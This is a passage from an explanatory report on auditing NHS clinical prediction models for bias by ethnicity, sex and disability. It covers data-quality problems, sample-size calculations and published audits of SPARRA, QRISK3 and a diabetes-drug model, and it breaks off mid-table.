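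NHS England's merged dataset records ethnicity for more people than GP records alone, but it agrees with the census no better, and for some groups worse, because it fills gaps with less reliable hospital entries. An audit report should therefore state the source of each ethnicity record and how the auditor resolved conflicts between sources. The auditor can also repeat the audit with a different rule for resolving conflicts to see whether the conclusion changes.

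### What miscoding does to an audit

Suppose a model finds 60% of cases in one group and 80% in a second group. If a fifth of the ill patients recorded in the first group really belong to the second, the auditor will calculate

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%

and report a gap of 16 percentage points instead of 20. The effect grows with the error rate:

| Share of the first group recorded correctly | Sensitivity the auditor finds | Apparent gap |
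|---|---|---|
| 96% | 61% | 19 points |
| 80% | 64% | 16 points |
| 50% | 70% | 10 points |
| 19% | 76% | 4 points |

The lowest share is the best result any NHS dataset achieved for "Other Black". In that row, the gap is four-fifths smaller, and an auditor would probably attribute the rest to chance.

These calculations assume that the second group's figure is right, which is roughly true when that group is the large White British one. They also assume that the wrongly coded patients come from the group for whom the model works well. If most patients wrongly coded as "Other Black" are Black African, and the model also finds 60% of cases in Black African patients, the miscoding will not hide any of the difference in performance.

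The disease rate in each group also affects the result, because sensitivity is calculated only from people who are ill. If a fifth of everyone recorded in the first group belongs to the second, and the disease is twice as common in the second, a third of the ill patients recorded in the first group will belong to the second. The auditor will then find a sensitivity of 67% for the first group.

An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for it. If the recorded figures are 64% for the first group and 80% for the second, and a fifth of the ill patients recorded in the first group belong to the second, the true figure for the first group is (64 − 0.2 × 80) / 0.8, or 60%. Razieh and colleagues published the cross-tabulations needed for a rough correction of this kind. The correction is wrong if the model performs differently for miscoded patients than for others in their real group. This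 could easily happen because patients who rarely see a doctor may have both less reliable ethnicity entries and less information for the model to use.

Random miscoding makes groups look more alike than they are, so it casts more doubt on a finding of no gap than on a finding of a gap. Errors that depend on the outcome, as in the hospital admission example, can make a gap appear where none exists. Miscoded ethnicity also affects the scores of any model that uses it as an input.

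### What the improvement plan commits to

In the *Ethnicity Recording Improvement Plan*, NHS England commits to making the quality of ethnicity data more visible and publishing more data by ethnicity. It will also share tools that help staff and patients with recording, help the bodies that buy care to set standards for providers, including private ones, and introduce a modern list of ethnicity categories. Until the new list arrives, it recommends using the 2021 census codes for new data products and leaving existing products unchanged.

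The plan also asks providers to make ethnicity a compulsory field with a "prefer not to say" option, track missing entries, and stop staff from deciding a patient's ethnicity from their appearance. It asks integrated care boards to write ethnicity data requirements into contracts.

Local results suggest that ethnicity recording can improve quickly. Neonatal units in the North West raised the share of records with complete ethnicity information from 70% to 90%, partly by showing each unit its own figures. Central London Community Healthcare NHS Trust went from 78% to 93% after giving staff a script for asking about ethnicity. Great Ormond Street Hospital, which updated its guidance and put up posters, had seen only a small increase early in its project.

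None of these case studies reports whether the new entries were accurate. A compulsory field could even reduce accuracy if a busy receptionist guesses to get past the screen. The plan includes a suitable check, agreement with census answers, but sets no target for agreement or completeness and gives no date for the new list. It warns that incomplete data could build racial bias into clinical algorithms, but its actions address the data, not the testing of models.

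The new list depends on a wider project led by NHS England, the Unified Information Standard for Protected Characteristics. In March 2026 the project had not yet made its recommendations to ministers, according to a ministerial answer in Parliament (Ahmed, 2026, *Department of Health and Social Care*). In October the health minister Karin Smyth said that a public consultation, beginning in early 2027, would cover whether to count Jewish and Sikh as ethnicities in NHS data (Smyth, 2026, *Lord Mann's review of antisemitism and other forms of racism in the NHS*).

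The government also plans a single patient record, which would bring each patient's information together. Patients might then need to answer the question only once, which could end many conflicts between services' records. A wrong answer would also spread to every service, so patients would need an easy way to see and correct it.

### Sex

Almost every patient has an entry for sex. Pineda-Moncusí and colleagues excluded only 403 of 61.8 million people because their sex was missing or their recorded age was impossible.

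The meaning of the sex entry is less clear. NHS systems hold patients' stated gender, their gender identity and, where a service requires it, their phenotypic sex (sex judged from physical characteristics). The health minister Baroness Merron (2025), in *Public Sector*, said that work was under way to define these items better and separate them. For now, an auditor who receives a column headed "sex" should ask which of them it contains.

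The sex recorded for a transgender patient can affect their treatment. Laboratories estimate kidney function from a blood test, age and sex. For a 50-year-old with a blood creatinine of 100 micromoles per litre, the formula that NICE recommends gives a result of about 75 for a man and about 57 for a woman. A result that stays below 60 for three months indicates chronic kidney disease. The recorded sex can therefore determine whether the same blood test counts as normal. If the formula does not suit the patient, a model that uses the result inherits the error.

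Changing the entry can also split a patient's history in two. Adults can ask to change the gender on their GP registration, and they may be given a new NHS number when they do. NHS England links a person's records across datasets by NHS number, date of birth and sex, so two of the three identifiers may change. Suppose a model flags a patient as likely to have a stroke, and the stroke happens after the change. If nobody has connected the two NHS numbers, the auditor will find no stroke on the flagged patient's record and will count a correct prediction as a false alarm.

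These errors barely affect a comparison between men and women. If 1 in 200 of the ill patients recorded as women were male, and a model found 60% of cases in women and 80% in men, the measured figure for women would be 60.1%. For transgender patients the errors can be serious, and an ordinary audit by sex will not reveal them.

*Independent review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender*, by the sociologist Alice Sullivan (2025), found a widespread loss of data on sex in health, policing and education. According to The Independent, the review, which the government commissioned in 2024, warned that patients who change their NHS gender marker may no longer be invited to the cancer screening they need. Sullivan recommended that public bodies collect sex at birth by default. She also advised the NHS against issuing new numbers and changed markers, partly because doing so makes it impossible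 to follow people's health after a gender transition (The Independent, *Sex and gender ID conflation ‘isn’t helpful’ for data collection, Streeting says*).

The health secretary stopped changes to under-18s' NHS numbers and gender markers, according to Primary Care Support England's *Sullivan review*, a notice to GP practices. In March 2026 Smyth told Parliament, in *Data, Statistics and Research on Sex and Gender Independent Review*, that the department was still assessing the review's recommendations. The Christian Institute, a campaign group, has since reported in *NHS embeds biological sex in core data* that staff must now record biological sex on patient records. Such a rule would not by itself correct older entries, which auditors will be using for years.

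University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026) reports some researchers' warning that the review's recommendations, if widely adopted, could harm the quality of research and threaten the rights of transgender people. For a bias audit, separate fields for sex and gender identity would be best. An auditor could then check a kidney model by sex and also see whether it works for transgender patients, provided the NHS protected this sensitive information well enough to earn patients' trust.

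In April 2025, the Supreme Court held in *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers* that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, and that a gender recognition certificate does not change a person's sex for the purposes of the Act. The Act still protects transgender people under the separate characteristic of gender reassignment. A public body that compares men and women to meet its equality duty therefore needs data on biological sex, which a field for stated gender does not always provide. It also has to consider transgender patients as a separate group, but it cannot reliably identify them in most NHS datasets.

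### Disability

Auditing by disability is harder because NHS records have no general field for it. The Equality Act counts a person as disabled if a physical or mental impairment has a substantial and long-term adverse effect on their ability to carry out normal day-to-day activities. "Substantial" means more than minor or trivial, and "long-term" usually means lasting, or likely to last, at least 12 months.

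A diagnosis in a patient's record does not always show whether they are disabled in law. If two people have arthritis, but one has an occasional sore knee and the other cannot climb stairs, only the second is likely to be legally disabled. Someone with severe pain that no doctor has explained can also be disabled, because the Equality Act 2010 does not require a diagnosis. The Act generally ignores the benefits of treatment, so a woman whose tablets prevent her epileptic seizures may still qualify. Cancer, HIV infection and multiple sclerosis count from the point of diagnosis, even if the person feels well.

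An auditor has to use a substitute, and the main ones pick out different people:

| Substitute | Whom it finds | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes | People with a recorded condition that often disables, such as stroke | People without a diagnosis, or whose doctor did not code it |
| GP learning disability register | People whose practice has identified a learning disability | Most people with a mild learning disability; people with any other kind of disability |
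| Reasonable Adjustment Digital Flag | People for whom staff have recorded a need for changes to care, such as longer appointments | People who need no changes, have not told anyone, or use a service that does not enter the flag |
| Linked census answers | People who reported a long-term condition that limited their daily activities in 2021 | People who became disabled later, did not answer, or have a condition that treatment controls |

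Diagnosis codes are the easiest to obtain, but they also include many people who are not disabled, which dilutes the group much as miscoded ethnicity does. Models also often use the same codes as inputs, as QRISK3 does with severe mental illness, so those patients' scores may already account for their condition. The audit then leaves out people whose condition is missing from both the group definition and the model's inputs, although the model is most likely to be wrong for them.

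The learning disability register causes a similar problem. Public Health England, the former national public health agency, estimated that GP registers contained only about a quarter of adults with a learning disability. People on the register can have an annual health check, so their records are likely to be fuller than those of people the practice has not identified. Suppose 100 people with a learning disability have undiagnosed heart disease, and 25 of them are on the register. If a model finds 18 of those 25 but only 33 of the other 75, an auditor using the register would report a sensitivity of 72%, when the true figure for all 100 is 51%. The audit would count the other 75 as people without a learning disability, a group in which they would be too few to affect the result.

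The Reasonable Adjustment Digital Flag exists to help staff treat patients properly, not to produce statistics. It is a good way to find people who face practical barriers, which can matter more than a diagnosis when an audit examines what happens after a patient gets a score. For example, a hospital could compare how often flagged and unflagged patients with the same score attended the follow-up appointment. But a patient without a flag may still be disabled, and a hospital that has just started using flags would have many disabled patients in its unflagged group.

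Census answers come closest to the legal definition of disability, because the 2021 census asked whether people had a condition lasting at least 12 months and whether it reduced their ability to carry out day-to-day activities. Razieh and colleagues studied ethnicity using census records that the Office for National Statistics had matched to NHS patient data for about 96% of the people counted. A similar link could show how well a national risk score works for disabled people. But the answers date from March 2021, and only approved researchers can use them, in a secure setting, so a hospital cannot check its own model this way.

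The studies by Obermeyer et al., Huang et al. and Wong et al. offer little guidance on disability, because they compared patients by race or ethnicity. To repeat such a study for disability, a researcher would first have to choose a proxy and justify it, and two researchers who chose different proxies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Until the NHS has a common definition of disability, an audit report should name the group it tested, such as "patients on the learning disability register", rather than call it "disabled patients".

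The Unified Information Standard covers all nine protected characteristics, so it could eventually give the NHS a disability field. A single yes-or-no entry would be of limited use to auditors. Speech-recognition software that fails people with slurred speech may work well for wheelchair users, and combining the two groups would hide the failure. Separate entries for difficulties with hearing, sight, speech, movement, and learning or memory would let auditors test a model on the patients it is most likely to fail.

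## How many patients an audit needs

Even if every outcome label and group code is correct, an audit of a small group can give the wrong answer by chance. The risk depends mainly on the number of patients in the group who have the outcome (events), not on the group's total size. Patients without the outcome add nothing to an estimate of sensitivity. A hospital could score 10,000 Bangladeshi patients and still have only a rough estimate of its model's sensitivity for them if only 50 had the disease.

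### Events and margins of error

The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. For a sensitivity p measured in E events, it is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / E)

| Events in the group | 95% interval around a measured sensitivity of 80% |
|---|---|
| 20 | ± 18 points |
| 50 | ± 11 points |
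| 100 | ± 8 points |
| 200 | ± 5.5 points |
| 500 | ± 3.5 points |

Halving the width of the confidence interval for sensitivity takes four times as many events. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, suggest a total width of no more than 10 percentage points, which takes about 246 events when sensitivity is 80%.

The precision of other measures depends on different patient counts. If the hospital's model wrongly flags 20% of the 9,950 Bangladeshi patients without the disease, the margin of error on that figure is only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 11 points for sensitivity. The auditor could therefore estimate the group's rate of false alarms much more precisely than its rate of missed cases.

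The formula fails when the sample is very small or the result is close to 0% or 100%. A model that finds 4 of 4 cases gets an interval of zero width, as if its sensitivity were certainly 100%. Whittle and colleagues recommend a method that adds two imaginary hits and two imaginary misses before calculating, which in this example puts the lower limit below 50%.

*Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease* shows how odd results for small groups can look. The model predicted which patients would not respond to the drug infliximab. It was right about all four patients aged 40 or over. Of the 22 patients under 16, two did not respond. The model scored both higher than the other 20, so its AUROC was a perfect 1.00, but it flagged neither, so its sensitivity was 0%. The researchers sensibly drew no conclusion about fairness.

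### Detecting a gap

Comparing two groups takes more data than describing one, because both figures are uncertain. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, adapt a standard formula from clinical trials. For two groups with the same number of events and true sensitivities p₁ and p₂, it comes to

events in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

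The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no gap. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists, which is called its power. To tell a sensitivity of 80% from one of 70%, the auditor needs 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 events in each group.

The next table converts numbers of events into numbers of patients, for an outcome that affects 2% of patients and a group that makes up 3% of the hospital's patients.

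| Sensitivity in the two groups | Events needed in each | Patients needed from the smaller group | Patients needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 54,500 | 1.8 million |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 14,500 | 480,000 |
| 80% and 60% | 79 | 3,900 | 130,000 |
| 80% and 50% | 36 | 1,800 | 60,000 |

These totals are somewhat too high, because a hospital that collected 290 events in the smaller group would have thousands in the larger one. Using all of them makes the larger group's figure nearly exact, so about 170 events in the smaller group are enough to detect the ten-point gap. Collecting that many still requires about 280,000 patients.

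A trust that admits 100,000 patients a year would need almost three years of admissions, by which time the developer may well have updated the model. In one year the trust would see about 60 events in the smaller group. It would miss a real ten-point gap about six times in ten, and could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 points or more. For most small ethnic groups and uncommon outcomes, one trust can therefore reliably detect only very large gaps. Common outcomes require far fewer patients. If 20% of patients have the outcome, a tenth as many are enough.

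Singh and colleagues' method also lets the auditor set a tolerance, a gap small enough to accept, and test whether the true gap exceeds it. If the auditor tolerates 5 points and the true gap is 10, the audit needs about 1,160 events in each group, four times as many as before.

Whether an audit finds a gap in a group therefore depends partly on whether the group has enough events. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) ran an audit on simulated records for 16 diseases and 15 patient characteristics. The number of diseases in which a characteristic showed a statistically significant gap was only moderately related to the size of the gap (rank correlation 0.56) and more closely related to the gap divided by the smallest gap the data could reveal (0.78).

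### Black children in the Welsh study

Crowley, Parkin and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care*, met this problem with national data. They used the SAIL Databank, a secure store of Welsh records, to link health, education and social care data on 26,820 children who had been in contact with social services, and trained several models to predict which children would have a recorded mental health problem. The model with the best AUROC, 0.75, missed every Black child in the test data who had one.

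The researchers could not say whether this was bias, because small numbers in the test data made differences between ethnic groups hard to disentangle, even though they had included children from all over Wales. About 90% of the children were White, and the model's sensitivity was low for every ethnic group.

The researchers tested for fairness on a fifth of the children, about 5,400. If 0.6% of them were Black, as in the Welsh population at the 2011 census, the test included roughly 32 Black children, perhaps six of whom had a mental health problem. A model that found 30% of cases in every ethnic group would miss all six about 12% of the time. Finding none of the six is compatible with a true sensitivity as high as 46%.

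The researchers could have measured sensitivity on about five times as many Black children by using cross-validation, as they had for AUROC. This method divides the children into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine, so every child is a test case once. If the model had missed all of the roughly 32 cases among the Black children, its true sensitivity for them would almost certainly have been below 11%.

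A council could refuse this model without proof of bias, because it would have no evidence that the model finds any Black child who needs help. The researchers also say the model needs refining and testing on other data.

### Ways to get more out of small groups

The easiest response is to merge small groups, but a merged group, like any broad ethnic category, can hide the gap the auditor is looking for. Merged groups may also differ between datasets. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* put every racial category with fewer than 20 patients into "Others". Asian patients had their own group in one dataset, while any Asian patients in the other were counted under "Others", so the two sets of results for "Others" do not describe the same mix of people. Merging makes most sense when there is a medical reason to expect the model to work similarly in the merged groups.

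Several hospitals can pool their patients, as Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*. Five trusts of the size described above could collect as many patients in one year as a single trust collects in five years. But hospitals differ in their scanners, coding and patients' illnesses, and ethnic groups are not spread evenly between them. If most of the Bangladeshi patients attend a hospital with an old scanner, a gap caused by the scanner will look like an ethnic gap. The auditor should compare groups within each hospital first and then combine the comparisons.

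Statistical shrinkage improves the estimate for a small group by borrowing information from others. In the simplest version, the auditor takes a weighted average of the group's own result and the overall result, giving the group's result less weight the fewer events it has. Suppose a model finds 4 of 10 cases in one group and 80% of cases overall, and sensitivity typically varies between groups by about 10 points. The group's result gets a weight of about 38%, and the shrunken estimate is 65%.

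Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) use a more flexible version in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. Their regression estimates a group's result partly from groups that share its age band, sex or ethnicity, and uses the data to set how much weight these similarities get. In tests on two public datasets and some partly simulated ones, it was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's result separately, especially for groups of fewer than 25 people.

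Shrinkage reduces random error but introduces systematic error. If the true sensitivity in the example is 40%, the estimate of 65% understates the gap by more than half. Shrunken estimates are more accurate on average but tend to be wrong for the groups that differ most from the rest, so an auditor should publish the raw counts beside them.

National linked records include enough patients to audit some models even in small groups. Among the 62 million people registered with GPs in England, a group that makes up one person in a thousand would have about 62,000 members and, at an outcome rate of 2%, about 1,240 events. These records can be used to audit a heart-risk score based on GP data, but not a model that uses scans or bedside-monitor data, because they do not contain its inputs. Researchers usually have to work inside a secure environment, so a company has to let them install its model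 there. The smallest groups also tend to have the least reliable ethnicity codes, and adding more records does not correct them.

The last option is to collect data on the group deliberately. Singh and colleagues show that equal numbers from each group are not always the most efficient split, and that the auditor should take more from the group whose result is more variable, such as one in which the disease is rarer. Only patients with the disease count towards sensitivity, so instead of following 14,500 people the auditor can find 290 patients from the group who are known to have had the disease and run the model on their earlier records or scans. The auditor cannot measure calibration or positive predictive value from this sample without adjusting for the real disease rate, and the sample leaves out people who were never diagnosed. It is still probably the most efficient option for a hospital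 or company that worries about missed cases in one group.

### Combinations of groups and many comparisons

A model can perform equally well for men and women, and for Black and white patients, but still miss more cases among Black women. Suppose it finds 90% of cases in white women and Black men but 70% in white men and Black women, with the same number of cases in each group. Comparisons by sex alone or ethnicity alone will show 80% for every group.

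Groups shrink quickly when an audit combines characteristics. In an example from Herlihy and colleagues, 5,000 American patients with diabetes included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Dividing the patients by sex, age and ethnicity produced 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 people. Each group would have far fewer events than patients. An auditor can choose a few combinations in advance for medical or social reasons, or use shrinkage, but cannot usefully test every combination separately.

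More comparisons also produce more false alarms. If an auditor compares 17 ethnic categories with the White British one, and the model works equally well for everyone, there is still about a 58% chance that at least one comparison will look significant at the usual 5% level. The simplest correction is to make each test 17 times stricter, but the audit would then need about 540 events in each group instead of 290 to detect the ten-point gap.

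Roy and colleagues use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the audit reports instead of trying to prevent every one. This suits a bias audit, because a false alarm usually leads to a closer look, while a missed gap can leave patients untreated. False alarms still do harm if a developer acts on them without checking. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* describes the risk that an attempt to make a model fairer will correct random noise instead of bias when groups are small.

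### Counts too small to publish

Secure data environments often forbid researchers from publishing very small counts, because someone might recognise a patient. The SAIL Databank requires every published result to cover at least five people. If a model found 9 of 12 cases in a small group, an auditor under such a rule could not publish the number of missed cases. The auditor may also have to withhold the 12 and the 9, because readers could subtract them to get the 3.

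The rule protects patients, but it also keeps results for the groups that audits already cover worst from being published. An auditor can often combine several years of data to make the counts large enough. If not, the report should at least name the group and explain that its numbers were too small to publish, because a reader who sees no row for Gypsy or Irish Traveller patients may assume that the audit did not check them.

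Privacy concerns can also prevent a second audit. Crowley and colleagues released only their simplest model, because the inner workings of complex models could contain sensitive data. The unreleased models include the one that missed every Black child, so nobody outside the team can test it on a larger group of Black children without their help.

### What the guidance asks for

The older rule of thumb was that testing a model on new patients takes at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman reached these figures by resampling a large dataset in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (2015). With 100 events in each group, a sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

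Riley and colleagues now advise against relying on such rules, because the number needed also depends on the model, its purpose and the spread of its scores. In their example, a model that predicts deterioration in patients in hospital with COVID-19, estimating AUROC precisely required 149 events, but estimating the calibration slope required 408 events, in 949 patients. The free software pmvalsampsize does the calculation. Auditors can also use it to find out how precise an existing dataset's results will be before they pay for access.

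That advice is about patients as a whole, but an auditor can apply the same calculation to each group. This is demanding, as the 408 events show. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, an article in the same series, says researchers should be expected to evaluate groups such as sex and ethnicity, "especially when sample sizes are large enough".

The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, comes closer to a rule for subgroups in its 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. A company that claims a particular level of performance in a subgroup should test enough of its members to support the claim statistically. Without such a claim, the company needs only "reasonable numbers of patients for each subgroup". This takes the cost of testing into account, but it gives companies a reason to claim nothing about small groups. In spring 2026 an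 FDA official said the agency still planned to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

If an audit finds that a model detects 40 of 50 cases in each of two groups, the measured gap in detection rates is zero, but the 95% interval for the true gap runs from 16 percentage points in one group's favour to 16 in the other's. The audit could correctly report "no significant difference", but that would be a poor reason to tell patients that the model works equally well for both groups.

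*MOTOR* (2023) describes a model that predicts the timing of future health events. The model ranked patients better than an older one in every group except American Indian and Alaska Native patients, for whom it scored 0.022 lower on a measure similar to AUROC. The researchers described this difference as within the margin of error. The interval ran from 0.209 worse to 0.171 better, which is too wide to tell whether the new model is better or worse for these patients. For women, the interval ran from 0.049 to 0.067 better, so the new model is an improvement for them.

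To support a claim of equality, the auditor has to reverse the burden of proof and show that any gap is acceptably small. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable gap, and claims that the model is good enough for the smaller group only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies inside that margin. Singh and colleagues suggest this approach for companies that want to show their own model is fair. If a model's true sensitivity is 80% in both groups, showing that sensitivity in the smaller group is no more than 10 percentage points lower takes about 250 events in each group, and a 5-point margin takes about 1,000 in each.

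A supplier with few Black patients in its study is likely to find no significant gap under the ordinary test, and can advertise that result, but it would fail the reversed test. The reversed test is fairer to patients when a missed case can kill, and a supplier that wants to sell across the NHS can reasonably bear the cost of meeting it for the larger ethnic groups.

However, applying the reversed test strictly to every group would block nearly every model, because no study will include 250 events in every small group. Withholding a useful model from a group could harm its members more than using it with care. For groups with too few events, an audit should report that the model's performance is unknown and give the interval. The hospital can then have clinicians check those patients' results more closely, and add each year's cases until the interval is narrow enough to support a decision.

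## What audits of risk scores have found

Researchers with access to national records or large research databases have enough patients to compare at least the bigger groups reliably. Their audits of scores that predict illness or hospital admission mostly find that calibration is fairly even between groups. Error rates at a decision threshold vary much more, and the largest differences are often between age groups.

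### Emergency admission in Scotland

SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year, on a scale from 1% to 99%. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for about 80% of the population from age, sex, deprivation, hospital records and prescriptions. GPs use the scores to plan care that might keep a patient out of hospital. In the past they received incentives to review patients scoring between 40% and 60%, to find high-risk people they did not already know about.

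Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, audited version 3 of the score, which Scotland has used since 2012. They calculated scores for 4.29 million people as of 1 May 2016 and checked who had an emergency admission or died in the following year.

| Groups compared | People | AUROC | Group with the higher false omission rate | Largest gap at any threshold (approximate) |
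|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 and over / 25 and under | 884,000 / 1,100,000 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 65 and over | 12 points |
| Men / women | 1,946,000 / 2,340,000 | 0.77 / 0.78 | Men | Under half a point |
| Most / least deprived fifth | 923,000 / 803,000 | 0.77 / 0.77 | Most deprived | 4 points |
| White / non-white | 2,862,000 / 933,000 | 0.71 / 0.70 | White | 5 points |
| Urban / rural | 3,571,000 / 713,000 | 0.78 / 0.76 | Urban | 1 point |
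| Mainland / islands | 4,204,000 / 80,000 | 0.77 / 0.78 | Mainland | Under 1 point |

The false omission rate is the share of unflagged patients who were then admitted or died. Thoma and colleagues call it a false negative rate, but it is different from the share of admissions that the score missed, and the two can point in opposite directions. Suppose a score is exactly right for everyone and GPs review patients who score 10% or more:

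| | 1,000 older people | 1,000 younger people |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with a score of 30% | 500 | 100 |
| Unflagged | 500, scoring 8% | 900, scoring 4% |
| Admissions among the flagged | 150 | 30 |
| Admissions among the unflagged | 40 | 36 |
| False omission rate | 8% | 4% |
| Sensitivity | 79% | 45% |

The older group has twice the younger group's false omission rate, yet the score misses only 21% of its admissions, compared with 55% in the younger group. The SPARRA result for over-65s therefore doesn't show that the score misses a larger share of their admissions, and it may miss a smaller share. The largest gaps in the SPARRA table also partly reflect differences in how often groups are admitted to hospital, because when the threshold is so high that almost nobody is flagged, the false omission rate is close to the group's overall rate of admission or death.

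Among flagged patients, the share who were not admitted was higher for people aged 25 and under, the least deprived, non-white people, and rural and island residents. Adjusting for age, sex and deprivation barely changed these differences. Among unflagged patients, the same adjustment cut the gap in admission rates between urban and rural areas to less than half a percentage point but widened the gap between the mainland and the islands to about 1.5 points.

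The reasons for admission account for some of the errors. Thoma and colleagues found that accidents, self-harm, assaults and complications of treatment were markedly over-represented among people who scored below 10% but were admitted or died, especially among men, young people, white people and people in the most deprived areas. Hospital and prescription records give little warning of such events. Breathing problems were easier to predict in most groups, particularly among over-65s. Heart and circulation problems were relatively easy to predict in the population as a whole but hard in over-65s, and digestive problems were hard in general. The researchers compared the mix of causes in each group but did not calculate how much of any gap between groups it explains.

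The results by ethnicity deserve little weight. Both the white and the non-white groups have a lower AUROC than the whole population, because the 491,000 people with no recorded ethnicity, whose average age was 62, are in neither group. Some ethnicity entries came from the COVID-19 vaccination programme, which began more than four years after the date of the scores. Nobody who died during the follow-up year can have an entry from that source, so excluding people without a recorded ethnicity probably removes many of the deaths the score was meant to predict.

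The non-white group is also implausibly large, at 933,000 people, while Scotland's 2022 census counted fewer than 400,000 people in non-white ethnic groups. It includes 29% of islanders and 24% of rural residents, so it may contain many white people from other parts of Britain. Thoma and colleagues warn that missing entries make the ethnicity results hard to interpret. However, they describe their cohort as whiter than Scotland as a whole, which does not fit their own figures.

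The researchers argue against changing SPARRA to equalise its error rates. Apart from the doubtful ethnicity groups, the score is well calibrated in every group, so a GP who wants to find the people most likely to be admitted should use the same threshold for everyone. Forcing the error rates to match would make the score worse at predicting admissions. This argument is persuasive for a service that only wants to prevent admissions, but less so if GPs read the score as a measure of need, for which admission is only a proxy. The researchers did not examine what GPs did with the scores, and say they therefore cannot identify which groups, if any, are disadvantaged.

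The researchers published the audit's results in an interactive dashboard that GPs can consult, along with the code to repeat the analysis, but the audit did not change the score. The dashboard also covers a fourth version of SPARRA, which was already planned for national use. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, by Liley, Bohner and colleagues, describes that version.

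### QRISK3, QDiabetes and QStroke

*Algorithmic Fairness of QPrediction Cardiometabolic Risk Prediction Models*, a 2025 audit, tested QRISK3 and two scores from the same family, QDiabetes (for type 2 diabetes) and QStroke. It compared the ten-year risks they predicted for UK Biobank participants with the participants' actual outcomes. After exclusions, the audit included 405,855 people for QRISK3, 458,700 for QDiabetes and 490,471 for QStroke.

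All three scores predicted more illness than occurred. This is common in UK Biobank because its volunteers, only about 5% of the people invited, are unusually healthy. Earlier research there found that QRISK3 overestimated risk by as much as 20%, mainly in older participants. Overestimation in volunteers is therefore weak evidence that the scores are too high for ordinary GP patients. Comparing groups is more useful, provided that volunteers from each group are healthier than average to a similar degree, but nobody can be sure that they are.

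The researchers decided in advance how close two groups' figures had to be to count as equal. By that standard, false negative rates and true negative rates (specificity) were unequal by ethnicity, education, household income and deprivation, but equal by immigration status. Calibration was more consistent across groups, and the researchers think that including ethnicity and deprivation in the scores may have helped.

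QDiabetes followed the same pattern except for ethnicity, where the differences ran in the opposite direction from those for QRISK3, probably because of how common each disease is in different ethnic groups. Black African and Caribbean men in the UK have less heart disease than white men, so QRISK3 gives them lower scores, and fewer of those who will have a heart attack reach the treatment threshold. Type 2 diabetes is more common in most minority ethnic groups, so QDiabetes gives them higher scores and flags more of the future cases, along with more people who will stay well. A GP practice that uses both scores could miss more heart disease and less diabetes in the same patients.

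An audit's conclusion also depends on how much difference between groups the auditor accepts as equitable. Other researchers using UK Biobank judged that QRISK3 performed equitably across deprivation groups.

QRISK3 can greatly underestimate risk in groups that no equality law mentions. *Determining cardiovascular risk in patients with unattributed chest pain* tested it on 374,917 GP patients with chest pain that doctors had not explained. The score ranked patients by risk reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.79 in men and 0.80 in women, but the number of cases of heart disease and stroke it predicted was only 53% of the number that occurred in men and 48% in women. On average, a woman in this group with a score of 5% had a real risk of about 10%, the level at which NICE recommends offering a statin. An audit that only compared men with women would find a small gap and miss the large underestimate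 in both.

Through several versions, QRISK has ranked patients better in some ethnic groups than in others. Tillin, Hughes and colleagues (2013), in *Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease*, followed 1,866 white European, 1,377 South Asian and 578 African Caribbean people in west London, and found that neither QRISK2 nor the older Framingham score worked consistently well in all three groups. The newest version, QR4, added inputs such as Down's syndrome and learning disability, but in England it raised AUROC only from 0.862 to 0.864 in women and from 0.848 to 0.849 in men, according to *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a 2025 review, reports clear differences between ethnic groups in how well the latest score ranks patients, and that adding nine clinical inputs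 did little to reduce them.

Genetic information may not widen these gaps. *Current polygenic risk scores are unlikely to exacerbate unfairness*, a 2025 preprint, tested QRISK3 with added genetic risk scores in 327,923 UK Biobank participants, because of concern that such scores work less well in some ancestry groups than in others.

### Choosing between two diabetes drugs

A score can also guide the choice of treatment. In 2025, researchers tested a model that predicts how much a patient's blood sugar will fall on each of two common types of diabetes drug, SGLT2 inhibitors and DPP-4 inhibitors. They used UK GP records from 2013 to 2020 that had not been used to build the model. The data covered 145,556 occasions when a patient started one of the drugs: 114,287 in White patients, 20,969 in South Asian patients, 6,663 in Black patients and 3,637 in patients of Mixed or other ethnicity.

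The model underestimated how much DPP-4 inhibitors lower blood sugar, and the error was larger in minority groups. The underestimate in HbA1c, the usual measure of long-term blood sugar, was 1.6 mmol/mol in White patients, 2.6 in South Asian patients and those of Mixed or other ethnicity, and 3.0 in Black patients. The researchers corrected these predictions for each group. The predictions for SGLT2 inhibitors needed no correction in the minority groups.

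| Ethnic group | Predicted extra fall in HbA1c on an SGLT2 inhibitor, after correction (mmol/mol) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
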